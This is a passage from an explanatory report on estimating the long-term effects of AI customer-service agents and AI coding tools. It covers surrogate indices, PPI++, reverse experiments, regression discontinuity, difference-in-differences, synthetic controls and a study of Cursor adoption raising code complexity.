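None of Sigerson and colleagues' examples comes from customer service, and most involve changes to feeds, notifications or adverts. The reassuring evidence also compares early and later measurements of the same metric, so it gives a company some reason to trust the direction of an early effect on churn. Most deployers have handle time instead, and the evidence gives no reason to think that churn will fall after handle time does.

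Sigerson and colleagues suggest that changing a chatbot's model or instructions may resemble adjusting a feed. If so, the platforms' experience is a fair guide to routine updates to an agent already in use. That experience applies less well to replacing human workers with an agent. The workshop's participants warned that early results can be a poor guide when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one.

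The replacement can also change the quality of service, and most published reversals involve such a change. On Taobao, the chats eligible for the agent became shorter but got lower ratings. Bing's experiment had a similar pattern, in which the number of visits improved but direct measures of quality worsened. This is a reason to doubt that the shorter chats are a sign of success. In Tannenbaum's trial, customers rated the sales agent and the human staff almost equally, so there is less reason to expect a reversal.

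A deployer can therefore learn within weeks whether it is in the riskier position. If an audit finds that the agent solves as many problems as the human workers did, and customers rate it as highly, the platforms' experience is somewhat reassuring. If the audit finds that quality has fallen, early gains in speed or volume deserve little weight until the deployer has a longer comparison.

The timing of effects in search and feed experiments is harder to apply to customer support. Many people use a search engine or a feed every day, so a decline in quality can affect their habits within two weeks. Customers contact support so rarely that they could take most of a year to have as many bad experiences as a Bing user might have in a few days. Support is also a small part of a broadband subscription, whereas search results are Bing's whole product, so the eventual effect on retention may be smaller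 as well as slower, and harder to detect for both reasons.

The few long trials of AI agents so far fit the platforms' general pattern. The AI callers at the Chinese lender still fell short after a year, though by much less than at first, and Tannenbaum's measures of later harm did not rise over five months. These trials cover debt collection and sales, and neither tested what happens when an agent takes over most of a company's customer service.

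## Predicting the long-term effect from early data

A company with a year-long holdout still has to make decisions in its second month, so it can try to estimate the later effect from the data it already has. A surrogate is an early measure that stands in for a later outcome, and the simplest one is the early value of the outcome itself. For example, a company that cares about six-month churn can start by comparing churn in the first month.

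When early churn is used to predict later churn, Sigerson and colleagues call it an autosurrogate, and the experts at their workshop agreed that it is often hard to beat. This is partly because first-month departures are part of the six-month total, and partly because early churn reflects everything about the agent that makes people leave quickly, including things nobody thought to measure. At Netflix, early and later decisions agreed 95% of the time, which also leaves little room for a more elaborate method to do better. But the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right.

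The company can estimate the size of the long-term effect by multiplying the early effect by a conversion factor. In the broadband example, a rise of 0.3 points in the first month became about 1.7 points over six months, so the factor would be nearly six. That calculation assumed that the monthly rates stayed the same, and the company cannot know whether they will without an earlier long test.

An autosurrogate works badly when the outcome is rare or has no short-term version. For example, few people book two holidays in a fortnight, and few broadband customers can leave before their contracts end. An autosurrogate may also mislead after a change as radical as replacing human workers with an agent. In these cases, the company needs other early signs of what customers will do.

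### Building a surrogate index

A surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method and the conditions under which it works. The broadband company would begin with last year's support customers. It would fit a statistical model of how their repeat contacts, ratings and downgrades in the first month related to whether they were still customers six months later. Next, it would apply the model to every customer in the new test, which gives each one a predicted chance of staying. Finally, it would average the predictions in each group and subtract:

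predicted effect = average of *m*(*S*, *X*) with the agent − average of *m*(*S*, *X*) in the holdout

Here *S* stands for a customer's early measures and *X* for facts known before the test, such as contract type. The function *m*(*S*, *X*) is the average later outcome, *Y*, among past customers with the same *S* and *X*. If *m* is a weighted sum, the predicted effect is the sum of the agent's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight.

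Suppose the company uses only repeat contacts, and its records give

retention = 0.90 − 0.10 × repeat-contact rate

Among past customers, 80% of those who made contact again about the same problem within seven days stayed, compared with 90% of the others. In the new test, the agent cuts the repeat-contact rate from 30% to 26%, which raises predicted retention from 87.0% to 87.4%.

The prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, *W* is the service a customer was assigned to, and *P* records whether the customer belongs to the past data or the new test. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar (|) means "among customers with the same".

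| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The two groups in the test were alike at the start | *W* ⊥ (*S*(0), *S*(1), *Y*(0), *Y*(1)) \| *X*, in the test |
| Surrogacy | Customers with the same early record are equally likely to stay, whichever service they had | *W* ⊥ *Y* \| *S*, *X*, in the test |
| Comparability | Customers with the same early record are as likely to stay now as in the past | *P* ⊥ *Y* \| *S*, *X* |

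*S*(0) and *S*(1) are the early measures a customer would have under the old service and with the agent, and *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the corresponding later outcomes. Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Surrogacy is much harder to satisfy, because the agent must affect retention only through the early measures, and nothing unmeasured can affect both those measures and retention.

A hidden cause can produce the company's formula even if repeat contacts do no harm. Suppose a fifth of past customers had a faulty line, and 70% of them contacted support again and 66% stayed. Among the other customers, 20% contacted support again and 92% stayed. Within each group, customers who contacted support again were as likely to stay as those who didn't. The company's records would still show about 80% retention among customers who contacted support again and 90% among those who didn't, because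 nearly half of the customers with repeat contacts had a faulty line. An agent that reduced repeat contacts without repairing any lines would leave retention unchanged, but the index would predict a gain of 0.4 points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with hidden causes like this one, but its corrections also depend on assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that the past data and the early test data aren't enough to test whether the three assumptions all hold. To check, the company would need later outcomes from the test, which it doesn't have yet.

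### Nine years of employment from six quarters of data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme called GAIN, which California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Researchers tracked both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

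Athey and colleagues tested whether anyone could have predicted this figure early on. They set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter as the early measures. The table compares the index with the early value of the outcome, which is the programme's average effect on employment up to that point.

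| Quarters of data | Early value, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early gain that later faded. The value after six quarters was therefore almost twice the true effect. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect because records of people at the other sites showed how much an early job was worth in the long run.

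The index also gave more precise estimates than the nine-year measurement, with standard errors 35% smaller. Predicted outcomes vary less from person to person than actual ones because they leave out the luck that affects people's later careers. This gain in precision is valid only if surrogacy holds.

This roughly held in Riverside when six quarters of data were used. Among people with the same employment record over those quarters, those in the programme had a long-run employment rate only 0.4 points higher, well within the margin of error. With only one quarter of data, the gap was 5.2 points. But the researchers could check this only because they had all nine years of results. Someone working in 1990 would not have known whether one, four or six quarters were enough, and the index gives very different estimates for each.

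Comparability failed when the researchers tested it. Over nine years, people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people at the other sites with the same early records, a statistically significant difference. The prediction still held, probably because the shortfall was similar in both groups and cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. A deployer can't assume that errors will cancel out this way.

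Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption instead, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Both ranges include losses and gains, so any conclusion about whether the programme helped or harmed depends on both assumptions.

The application also had an advantage that a service company may lack. Its index used early employment to predict later employment, so it was a refined autosurrogate. An index that predicts churn from repeat contacts relies on a measure that is much less similar to the outcome.

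### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the broadband company's formula is correct, and repeat contacts really do cost it customers. The agent cuts them from 30% to 26%, which adds 0.4 points to retention. But the agent's manner also makes customers trust the company less, and this costs 1 point of retention without affecting repeat contacts. The true effect is

0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 points

The index predicts a gain while the company is losing customers. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which the effect on the early measure is the opposite of the effect on the later outcome. On Taobao, ratings fell while repeat contacts held steady, so an index built only on repeat contacts would have missed whatever customers disliked.

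Adding ratings to the index would probably catch part of the lost trust. Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early measures for this reason. In their example, people click on a clickbait advert but don't buy, so an index based on clicks alone overrates the advert. Adding time spent on the seller's website makes the index more accurate.

The company can also consider how much of the agent's effect the index might miss. If the effect through unmeasured routes is at most 1 point in either direction, and the past relation still holds, the true effect lies within 1 point of the prediction. Here that means anything from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.4, so the company can't decide from the index alone whether to keep the agent. The 1-point limit is also a guess.

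The usual confidence interval hides this problem because it can be very narrow even when a weak surrogate gives the wrong answer. With 15,000 customers in each group, the interval around the predicted gain runs from about 0.3 to 0.5 points, which looks convincing. An interval based on actual retention would be about 1.5 points wide. The index produces a narrower one because it gives every customer a predicted chance of staying of either 80% or 90%, which varies much less than the actual outcome of staying or leaving. Sigerson and colleagues note that this false precision is worst when the early measures explain little of the later outcome.

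People can also make an index fail by trying to improve it, which is another case of Goodhart's law, with a statistical model as the target. One of the workshop's participants described how a team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before. A support team could do the same by having its agent advise customers to wait eight days before writing again. Repeat contacts within seven days would fall, and the index would predict better retention, although nobody's problem had been solved any sooner.

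### How often a bad index goes unnoticed

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, measured these failures by simulating tests in which the true effect was known. In the main simulations, 10,000 customers had early measures, but only a random fifth had reached the end of the period for the later outcome. Chen compared seven methods, including a surrogate index fitted to that fifth and a more cautious alternative called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference. PPI++ starts from the outcomes that are already known:

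estimate = measured effect among customers with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all customers − predicted effect among customers with known outcomes)

The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the fifth and everyone else. Any errors in the prediction model affect both sides of the minus sign in the same way, so they cancel on average. The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless model gets a weight near zero.

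When surrogacy held, the index reduced the typical error by about two thirds compared with using known outcomes alone, while PPI++ reduced it by less than 30%. The next table covers cases where part of the effect bypassed the early measure. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the early measure | Index intervals that contain the truth | PPI++ intervals that contain the truth |
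|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

An index fitted to earlier data failed in a similar way when the relation between the early measure and the outcome had since changed. After the relation became 40% steeper, the index's intervals contained the true effect only 30.9% of the time. In another simulation, where the early measure moved in a misleading direction and the agent's direct effect was large, the index estimated an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was 0.41.

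A company can check for such failures by seeing whether the index and PPI++ disagree, but Chen found that this check often misses harmful ones. With 10,000 customers, a bypass of about 9% to 37% of the effect made the index's intervals unreliable, yet the check detected it less than half the time. With 100,000 customers, the range was 3% to 16%. A larger test detects smaller failures, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so smaller failures become harmful.

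The same thing happened with real customers. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 people, Chen used visits to a shop's website to predict the effect of emails on purchases. The emails brought in more visitors and also made visitors slightly more likely to buy. The index didn't account for the second effect, so it underestimated the emails' effect on purchases by 25%, but the check detected the problem in only 11% of trials. In an advertising experiment with almost 14 million people, the index underestimated the effect by 49%, and the check detected the problem in every trial.

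PPI++ needs enough known outcomes in each group. Its intervals contained the full-data result only 85% of the time in samples of 30,000 from the advertising experiment, where purchases were very rare. It also assumes that customers with known outcomes are typical. In practice they are the ones who joined first, and their outcomes will understate the effect if it grows while the company is still enrolling people. In one simulation of this, the intervals contained the true effect 57% of the time.

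The surrogate index did much better at screening many small ideas. Chen simulated a company that ran 200 experiments and launched the changes that looked good. Compared with using known outcomes alone, the index cut the value lost through bad decisions by 52%, and PPI++ cut it by 12%. But when a tenth of the experiments had effects that reversed, harmful launches under the index rose from about 0.2 per 200 experiments to 3. A company testing 200 wordings for its chat window might accept that risk, but it is less attractive for a single decision about who handles customer service.

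### Learning from past experiments

The faulty lines misled the broadband company because its past customers already differed before they contacted support. Past experiments can avoid that problem. Suppose the company has run 30 randomised tests of changes to its support and knows how each change affected repeat contacts and six-month retention. Faulty lines were about equally common in both groups of every test, so they can't explain why changes that reduced repeat contacts also improved retention. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develop methods based on this idea.

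Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that surrogates learned from experiments are better than those learned from observing customers, when a company has the choice. In the long Pandora advertising experiment, several methods based on observation gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. However, two organisations at the workshop had found that their observational indices usually led to the same decisions as the real long-term outcomes, which is possible because a biased index can still rank changes correctly.

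Most companies have too few long experiments to learn from. They need at least as many as there are early measures in the index, and far more for a precise answer. The experiments should also resemble the new one. An index learned from tests of notifications may badly mispredict the effect of a change to search results, and tests of opening hours or hold music would probably be little help in predicting the effect of an AI agent.

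Even a large collection of experiments can mislead because of correlated measurement error. Suppose 30 tests gave both groups the same service. In some of them, one group would by chance contain more customers with faulty lines. That group would have more repeat contacts and lower retention, so a chart of the 30 results would show a strong relation between repeat contacts and retention, even though no test had any effect.

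With real but small effects, the result is a mixture:

estimated slope = (*V* × true slope + *N* × slope among customers) ÷ (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance of the true effects on the early measure between experiments, and *N* is the variance due to chance. With about 4,200 customers per group, chance moves the difference in repeat-contact rates by around 1 percentage point. If the true effects vary by the same amount, *V* equals *N*. In the faulty-line example, the true slope is 0 and the slope among customers is −0.10, so the slope estimated from the experiments would be −0.05. The company would think the experiments had removed all of the hidden cause's effect on the slope, but half would remain.

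Larger experiments reduce this error. The company can also split each experiment at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer create a false relation between early and later effects. Noise in the early measure will still make the estimated slope too flat unless the company corrects for it. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) addresses the same problem by estimating how the true effects vary together.

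*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents Experiment Reservoir Surrogate, a method that finds past experiments whose daily effects followed a similar path to those in the new test, then uses their later effects to predict the new test's later effect. Because the method predicts the later effect directly from earlier effects, it doesn't require the assumption that early measures carry the whole effect on each customer.

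The researchers tried this on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery platform, using the effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. They trained the method on 50 to 140 experiments at a time and tested it on the next 50. It made smaller errors than forecasting each group's average separately and subtracting one from the other.

The DoorDash data also gave reasons to distrust an ordinary surrogate index. Effects followed a significantly different trend from the outcomes, which is evidence that surrogacy and comparability do not both hold. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 checks, the experiments most similar to a given test also followed a different pattern from the rest. But Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages, so they could not compare their method with an index built from individual customers. Day 55 is also too early to say much about annual contracts, and the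 method does not yet provide intervals for its predictions.

### Combining a sensitive measure with the one that matters

Sometimes a company can already measure the outcome it cares about, but too imprecisely to base a decision on it. Chou proposes a weighted average for this case:

blended effect = *a* × effect on the proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on the main outcome

A proxy is a more sensitive measure that tends to move with the main outcome. The best weights are approximately proportional to

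(Σ + (1 + *z*²) × 2Ω ÷ *n*)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects on the two measures varied across past experiments, and Γ describes how each effect varied with the true effect on the main outcome. Ω is the variation between individual users, *n* is the number of users per group, and *z* is the threshold for statistical significance. In a small test, the noise term is large, which puts more weight on the proxy. As *n* grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and weight shifts to the main outcome.

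Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 altered versions, using clicks as the proxy for plays, the main outcome. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best blend was 52% clicks and 48% plays. At 25 million, it was about 90% plays, and below about 2 million, it was all clicks. Chou estimated that using the blend produced a larger gain per experiment than using either measure alone across the whole range of test sizes.

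Relying on the proxy alone becomes riskier as a test grows. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the main outcome. With the baseline settings, the chance of launching such a change because of the proxy works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. A larger test is better at detecting real changes in clicks, including those that don't affect plays.

A service company should be careful about copying the weights. The formula is designed to give the best average return over many experiments, and the blended figure isn't an estimate of churn. With 15,000 customers per group, the formula might put almost all the weight on repeat contacts, which would leave the company exposed to the surrogate paradox. The company would also need past experiments to estimate Σ and Γ.

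### What a company can use for its first agent

A company deploying its first AI agent has no past experiments with agents, and its records describe customers served by humans. The same early behaviour may mean something different after a chat with an agent. Customers who don't contact support again after talking to a human have usually had their problem solved, but after talking to an agent, more of them may have given up. Suppose this lowers retention among customers who don't contact support again from 90% to 88%. Even with repeat contacts down to 26%, total retention would fall by about 1.1 points, while an index fitted to the old records would predict a gain of 0.4 points.

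The agent also stays in place after the early measurements end. Last year's customers who had a bad first month then dealt with human workers, while customers in the test will keep dealing with the agent. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the usual surrogacy assumption because it keeps affecting people after the early data stop.

Early churn in the test is therefore the best place to start, because it comes from customers who had the agent and doesn't require a model of how people behaved under the old service.

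PPI++ can be used once some customers have completed the full period. In the earlier enrolment plan, 3,000 of the 15,000 customers per group have six-month results at the end of July, which is one fifth, as in Chen's main simulations. But repeat contacts explain only about 2% of the variation in retention in the broadband example, so PPI++ would shrink the standard error by less than 1%. Better predictors, such as contract type and time as a customer, would help more. The company should also check whether the agent has changed since January, because the first customers may have dealt with a worse version than later customers will.

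The company can also use the July results to test surrogacy directly, by comparing retention between customers with the same early record who did and didn't have the agent. But if the agent lowers retention by 1 percentage point through lost trust, a test with 3,000 customers per group has only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. Finding none in July would therefore be little reason to trust the index.

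An index fitted to records of human service can still serve as a warning. If it predicts a loss, the company can audit more chats or delay an expansion, which does little harm if the prediction is wrong. A predicted gain shouldn't count as evidence for giving the agent more work, because an agent's effects on trust are what those records are least likely to capture.

The first long holdout makes later predictions more credible. Once it ends, the company can fit a new index to data from customers who actually had the agent, and check how well the old index would have predicted the result. The new index would be most useful for small updates to the same agent. If the company later lets the agent handle cancellations as well as router faults, it will need another long comparison.

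## Estimating the harm when no holdout was kept

Some companies give an agent to every customer at once and investigate churn only when it rises. The easiest comparison at that point, between customers whose problem the agent handled alone and customers who reached a human, is badly misleading because the two groups had different problems.

Suppose 10,000 customers contact support and all start with the agent. Of these, 6,000 have an easy problem and 4,000 a hard one. Over the next six months, 8% of those with easy problems and 15% of those with hard ones leave, whoever helps them. The agent finishes 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and escalates the rest.

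| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Customers who leave | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished | 4,800 | 800 | 504 | 9.0% |
| The customer reached a human | 1,200 | 3,200 | 576 | 13.1% |

The agent seems to cut churn by four points, although it has no effect. If dealing with the agent instead made every customer one point more likely to leave, churn would rise by a point in both groups, because customers who reached a human dealt with the agent first. The agent would still seem to cut churn by four points.

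Comparing customers within each type of problem helps only if the company's records capture what made a problem hard. Even among billing questions, the agent will still finish the simpler ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a study of software developers at one company. Developers who took up AI tools early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed that existing gap to the tools.

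Four other methods do better. The table puts the most credible first.

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption | A check that can expose failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore human service for a random group | A human team and several months of new churn data | The restored service resembles the old one, and past dealings with the agent have worn off | See whether new customers, who have no such past, show a larger effect |
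| Compare customers either side of a routing threshold | The number that decided the routing, for every contact, and later churn | Nothing else changes at the threshold | Look for a jump at the same point before the launch |
| Compare regions that switched at different times | Churn in each region before and after the first switch | Without the agent, churn would have changed equally in both | Repeat the sum for an earlier period |
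| Compare one region with a weighted mix of others | A long monthly record for all of them | The mix would have gone on tracking the region | Pretend that each of the other regions switched |

### Restoring human service for a random group

The company returns a randomly chosen group of customers to human service while everyone else keeps the agent. Kohavi and colleagues call this a reverse experiment in their textbook, and Facebook calls it a backtest. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a user interface change that went through three experiments at Facebook. The team made the winning version the default for everyone, then started a smaller experiment that gave half of its participants the original version, to check the decision after a long period.

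If a worried manager brought humans back for everybody, the company would again have nothing to compare with. In an example from Microsoft, a metric declined after a feature update, but it declined just as fast among users who still had the old version, so withdrawing the update would not have reversed the decline.

The rules for a long holdout also apply here, especially the rule to keep waiting times close to their old level. If the company has dismissed its experienced workers, a newly hired team may give worse service than the old one did, which would make the agent look less harmful than it was.

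### What a late reversal cannot recover

Random assignment makes the two groups alike when the reverse experiment starts, but both may already differ from the customers the company had before the launch.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 support customers strongly dislike dealing with an agent. With human service, 10% of all customers leave every six months. With the agent, 30% of those 1,000 leave every six months, and the others still leave at the 10% rate. The agent therefore raises the share of customers who leave in the first six months by 2 points, from 10% to 12%. After a year, 7,780 customers remain, compared with 8,100 under human service, and only 490 of them dislike the agent.

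If the company runs a reverse experiment and restoring humans removes all of the dislike, churn in the restored group will be 1.3 points lower over the next six months. If half of the dislike persists, the difference will be 0.6 points. The company might then conclude that the agent's harm is within a tolerable loss of 1 point, when its effect at launch was twice that limit. Detecting the smaller difference would also take about 38,500 customers per group, compared with 3,800 for the original 2 points.

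Lingering distrust is a realistic worry, since the harm outlasted its cause both at Bing and at the Chinese lender.

The 0.6-point figure is still the right number for deciding whether to bring humans back now. But it doesn't measure the damage already done, because neither group includes the 320 missing customers.

A company that kept no holdout can still randomly assign new customers, who have never dealt with the agent, to human service or the agent when they join, then follow both groups as it would in an ordinary holdout. The result may not apply to earlier customers, because people who dislike automated service may now be avoiding the company. To estimate the effect on those earlier customers, the company needs records from the time it switched to the agent.

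### Customers either side of a routing threshold

Some companies use a numeric cutoff to decide which contacts go to the agent. Suppose the broadband company sends billing disputes of less than $50 to the agent and larger ones to a human. Customers disputing $49 are much like those disputing $51, so noticeably higher churn just below $50 than just above it would suggest that the agent is the cause. This method is called regression discontinuity, and the debt-collection study used it at its 300-yuan threshold.

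effect = churn just below the threshold − churn just above it

Suppose 10.9% of customers who dispute $40 to $50 leave, compared with 10.2% of those who dispute $50 to $60. The raw gap is 0.7 percentage points. If churn otherwise rises by 0.1 points for every extra $10 in dispute, extending the trend on each side to $50 gives 10.95% and 10.15%, so the estimated gap at $50 is 0.8 points.

The method fails if something else changes at $50. The company may refund small disputes automatically, and the jump in churn would then mix the effect of the agent with the effect of the refund. Customers may also learn that a claim of $51 will be handled by a person. A pile-up of claims just above $50 would reveal this. A jump in churn at $50 in the year before the launch would reveal a difference that existed before the agent.

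Regression discontinuity also needs a lot of customers. If disputes are evenly spread, fitting a separate line on each side of $50 roughly doubles the standard error compared with a randomised test of the same size, so the company needs about four times as many people. Detecting a 1-point rise in churn would take about 59,000 customers on each side, all with disputes fairly close to $50. A large lender or retailer might have that many, but the broadband company has only 60,000 support users in total. The result would also apply only to disputes of around $50, and the effect may be quite different when the agent handles a broken connection.

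### Regions that switched at different times

Suppose the broadband company gave the agent to its North region in January and its South region in July. From January to June, the South shows roughly what would have happened without the agent. The two regions needn't have the same churn, because the company compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (North after − North before) − (South after − South before)

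This is difference-in-differences. The table gives six-month churn among support customers.

| | July to December | January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (agent from January) | 9.0% | 10.4% | +1.4 points |
| South (human service) | 8.0% | 8.6% | +0.6 points |
| Difference | | | +0.8 points |

An analyst who only compared the North before and after would have attributed all 1.4 points to the agent. Judging by the South's figures, 0.6 of those points would probably have happened anyway. If the agent caused the other 0.8 points, it loses $4.80 per customer at $600 per departure. It also saves $6 per customer, so the net gain is still $1.20.

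If the company also raised its prices in the North in February, and this alone added 0.8 points to churn there, the table would look the same even though the agent had no effect. If the company instead raised prices in the South, and this added 0.5 points to churn there, churn in the South would otherwise have risen by only 0.1 points. The agent's true effect would then be 1.3 points, and it would be losing the company $1.80 per customer.

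The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that churn in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the agent. The usual check is to repeat the calculation for a period before either region had the agent, when the result should be close to zero. This would show if churn was already rising faster in the North, but it would not detect the effect of a price rise in only one region after the launch.

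Customers who never contacted support provide another check, because a price rise affects them but the agent hardly does. If their churn also rose by 0.8 points more in the North than in the South, the agent probably didn't cause the difference. However, a price rise also makes people call to complain, which changes who counts as a support customer and weakens this check.

Two regions are also very few for this comparison. With 30,000 support customers in each region in each period, the 95% interval around the 0.8-point estimate runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 points, but it accounts only for chance differences between customers. If each region's churn also tends to drift by half a point from one half-year to the next for local reasons, the interval widens to between −0.7 and 2.3 points, which includes zero.

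More regions help, but comparing them can mislead if the agent's effect grows over time. Suppose the agent adds 0.5 points to churn in a region's first six months of use and another 0.5 in the next six. If the North gets the agent in January and the South gets it in July, churn rises by 0.5 points in both regions between July and December. Using the North as the comparison for the South then gives an effect of zero, even though the agent raised churn in both. The company should therefore compare each region only with regions that have not yet switched.

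Older regression methods make the bad comparison automatically. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) tested several methods on simulated software teams, where the true effects of AI were known. The standard older method underestimated those effects by 8% to 16%, simple before-and-after comparisons overestimated them, and newer methods designed for staggered adoption recovered them.

### A weighted mix of similar regions

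Sometimes only one region switches and no other region resembles it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several regions, with weights chosen so that the average follows the first region's churn as closely as possible before the launch. The effect in month *t* is then

churn in the region that switched − (*w*₁ × churn in region 1 + *w*₂ × churn in region 2 + …)

The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose that for three years before the launch, an average of churn weighted 60% to the East and 40% to the West closely tracked churn in the North. After the launch, monthly churn is 1.4% in the East and 1.65% in the West, so the weighted average predicts 1.5% for the North. If the North's actual churn is 1.8%, the estimated harm is 0.3 percentage points.

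The long record is essential because, with only six months of data and ten regions to choose from, some mix will fit almost perfectly by luck and then diverge. To test for this, the company can pretend that the launch happened a year earlier and check whether a gap opens at the false date. It can also treat each of the other regions as though it had switched. If several of them show gaps as large as the North's, the North's gap is unremarkable. With only five other regions, the North would have the largest gap by chance one time in six, so even that result would be weak evidence.

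This method ranks last because, as with difference-in-differences, a local price change can be mistaken for an effect of the agents, and choosing the weights adds more room for error. A company that switched every region on the same day would have to build the mix from other companies' churn data, which it rarely has, and those companies may have introduced agents too.

### A full case: software projects that adopted Cursor

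The best worked example of using difference-in-differences to measure a slow harm from AI comes from software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined whether projects that adopted Cursor produced more code, and how the quality changed. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can change many files at once and, in later versions, carry out whole tasks.

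Nobody had assigned Cursor at random, and GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, doesn't record who uses Cursor. The researchers therefore searched for Cursor configuration files and took the date of the first one in each project as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

Projects that adopt a new tool tend to be busier and grow faster than others. To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its activity in each of the previous six months. They matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main programming language, which gave a comparison group of 1,380 projects.

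Next, they used only the months without Cursor, from both groups, to fit a model of what each project would normally have done:

expected outcome = project's usual level + change common to all projects that month + adjustments for size, age and activity

The estimated effect of Cursor is the average difference between what adopters did and what this model predicted they would do. The model never uses data from a project that already has Cursor, so it avoids the mistake of comparing late adopters with early ones.

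| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The increase in lines added was brief, which the average does not show. Projects added 281% more lines in the first month and 48% more in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months that the researchers followed. (One passage in the paper gives the rise in complexity as 25.1%, but the results table gives 41.6%.) A team that judged Cursor by its first month would have seen output almost quadruple, and could not have known that the gain would fade while the extra complexity remained.

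Much of the rise in warnings reflects the larger amount of code. In a second analysis, which adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. That analysis also suggests complexity slows later work. By its coefficients, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 39%, so a 41.6% rise would cut them by about 22%. (The paper's text gives larger figures, which don't match its table.) A 22% cut is too small to explain why such a large early gain vanished. The researchers think many developers also lost interest in the tool, and the gain in output did last in months when people were still editing their Cursor files.

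### How far to trust the Cursor estimates

The study passes the usual check, since the two groups showed no significant difference in trend on any of the five outcomes before adoption. Warnings and complexity also increased more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files wrote most of the code, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

The main remaining doubt, similar to the price change in the North, is that a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to start a large project. Output would then jump in the month of adoption and the code would grow more complex even without the tool. No test on earlier months could detect the effect of a project that had not yet started. The researchers accept that matching can't remove influences they did not observe.

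A configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor, not how much the team used it, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Warnings and complexity are early signs of trouble rather than failures. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to a company with compulsory code review.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to newer tools that write and submit whole changes themselves, which most of their projects adopted in mid-2025. Among the 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor, complexity rose by 35%, warnings by 18% and commits by 36%. Among the 117 projects that already used such an editor, complexity rose by 43% while commits barely changed. But complexity in this second group was already significantly higher two months before the projects adopted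 the agent, when the agent's effect should have been zero. Such early differences, which the researchers call concerning, make the 43% estimate less reliable.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, split the first group by whether a project had stored written instructions for its AI tools. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without them and by 27% in projects with them. This is weak evidence that the instructions halve the damage. The gap between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if one treats them as independent, so it could easily be chance. Careful teams may also be more likely to write instructions. The paper presents the result only as a hypothesis.

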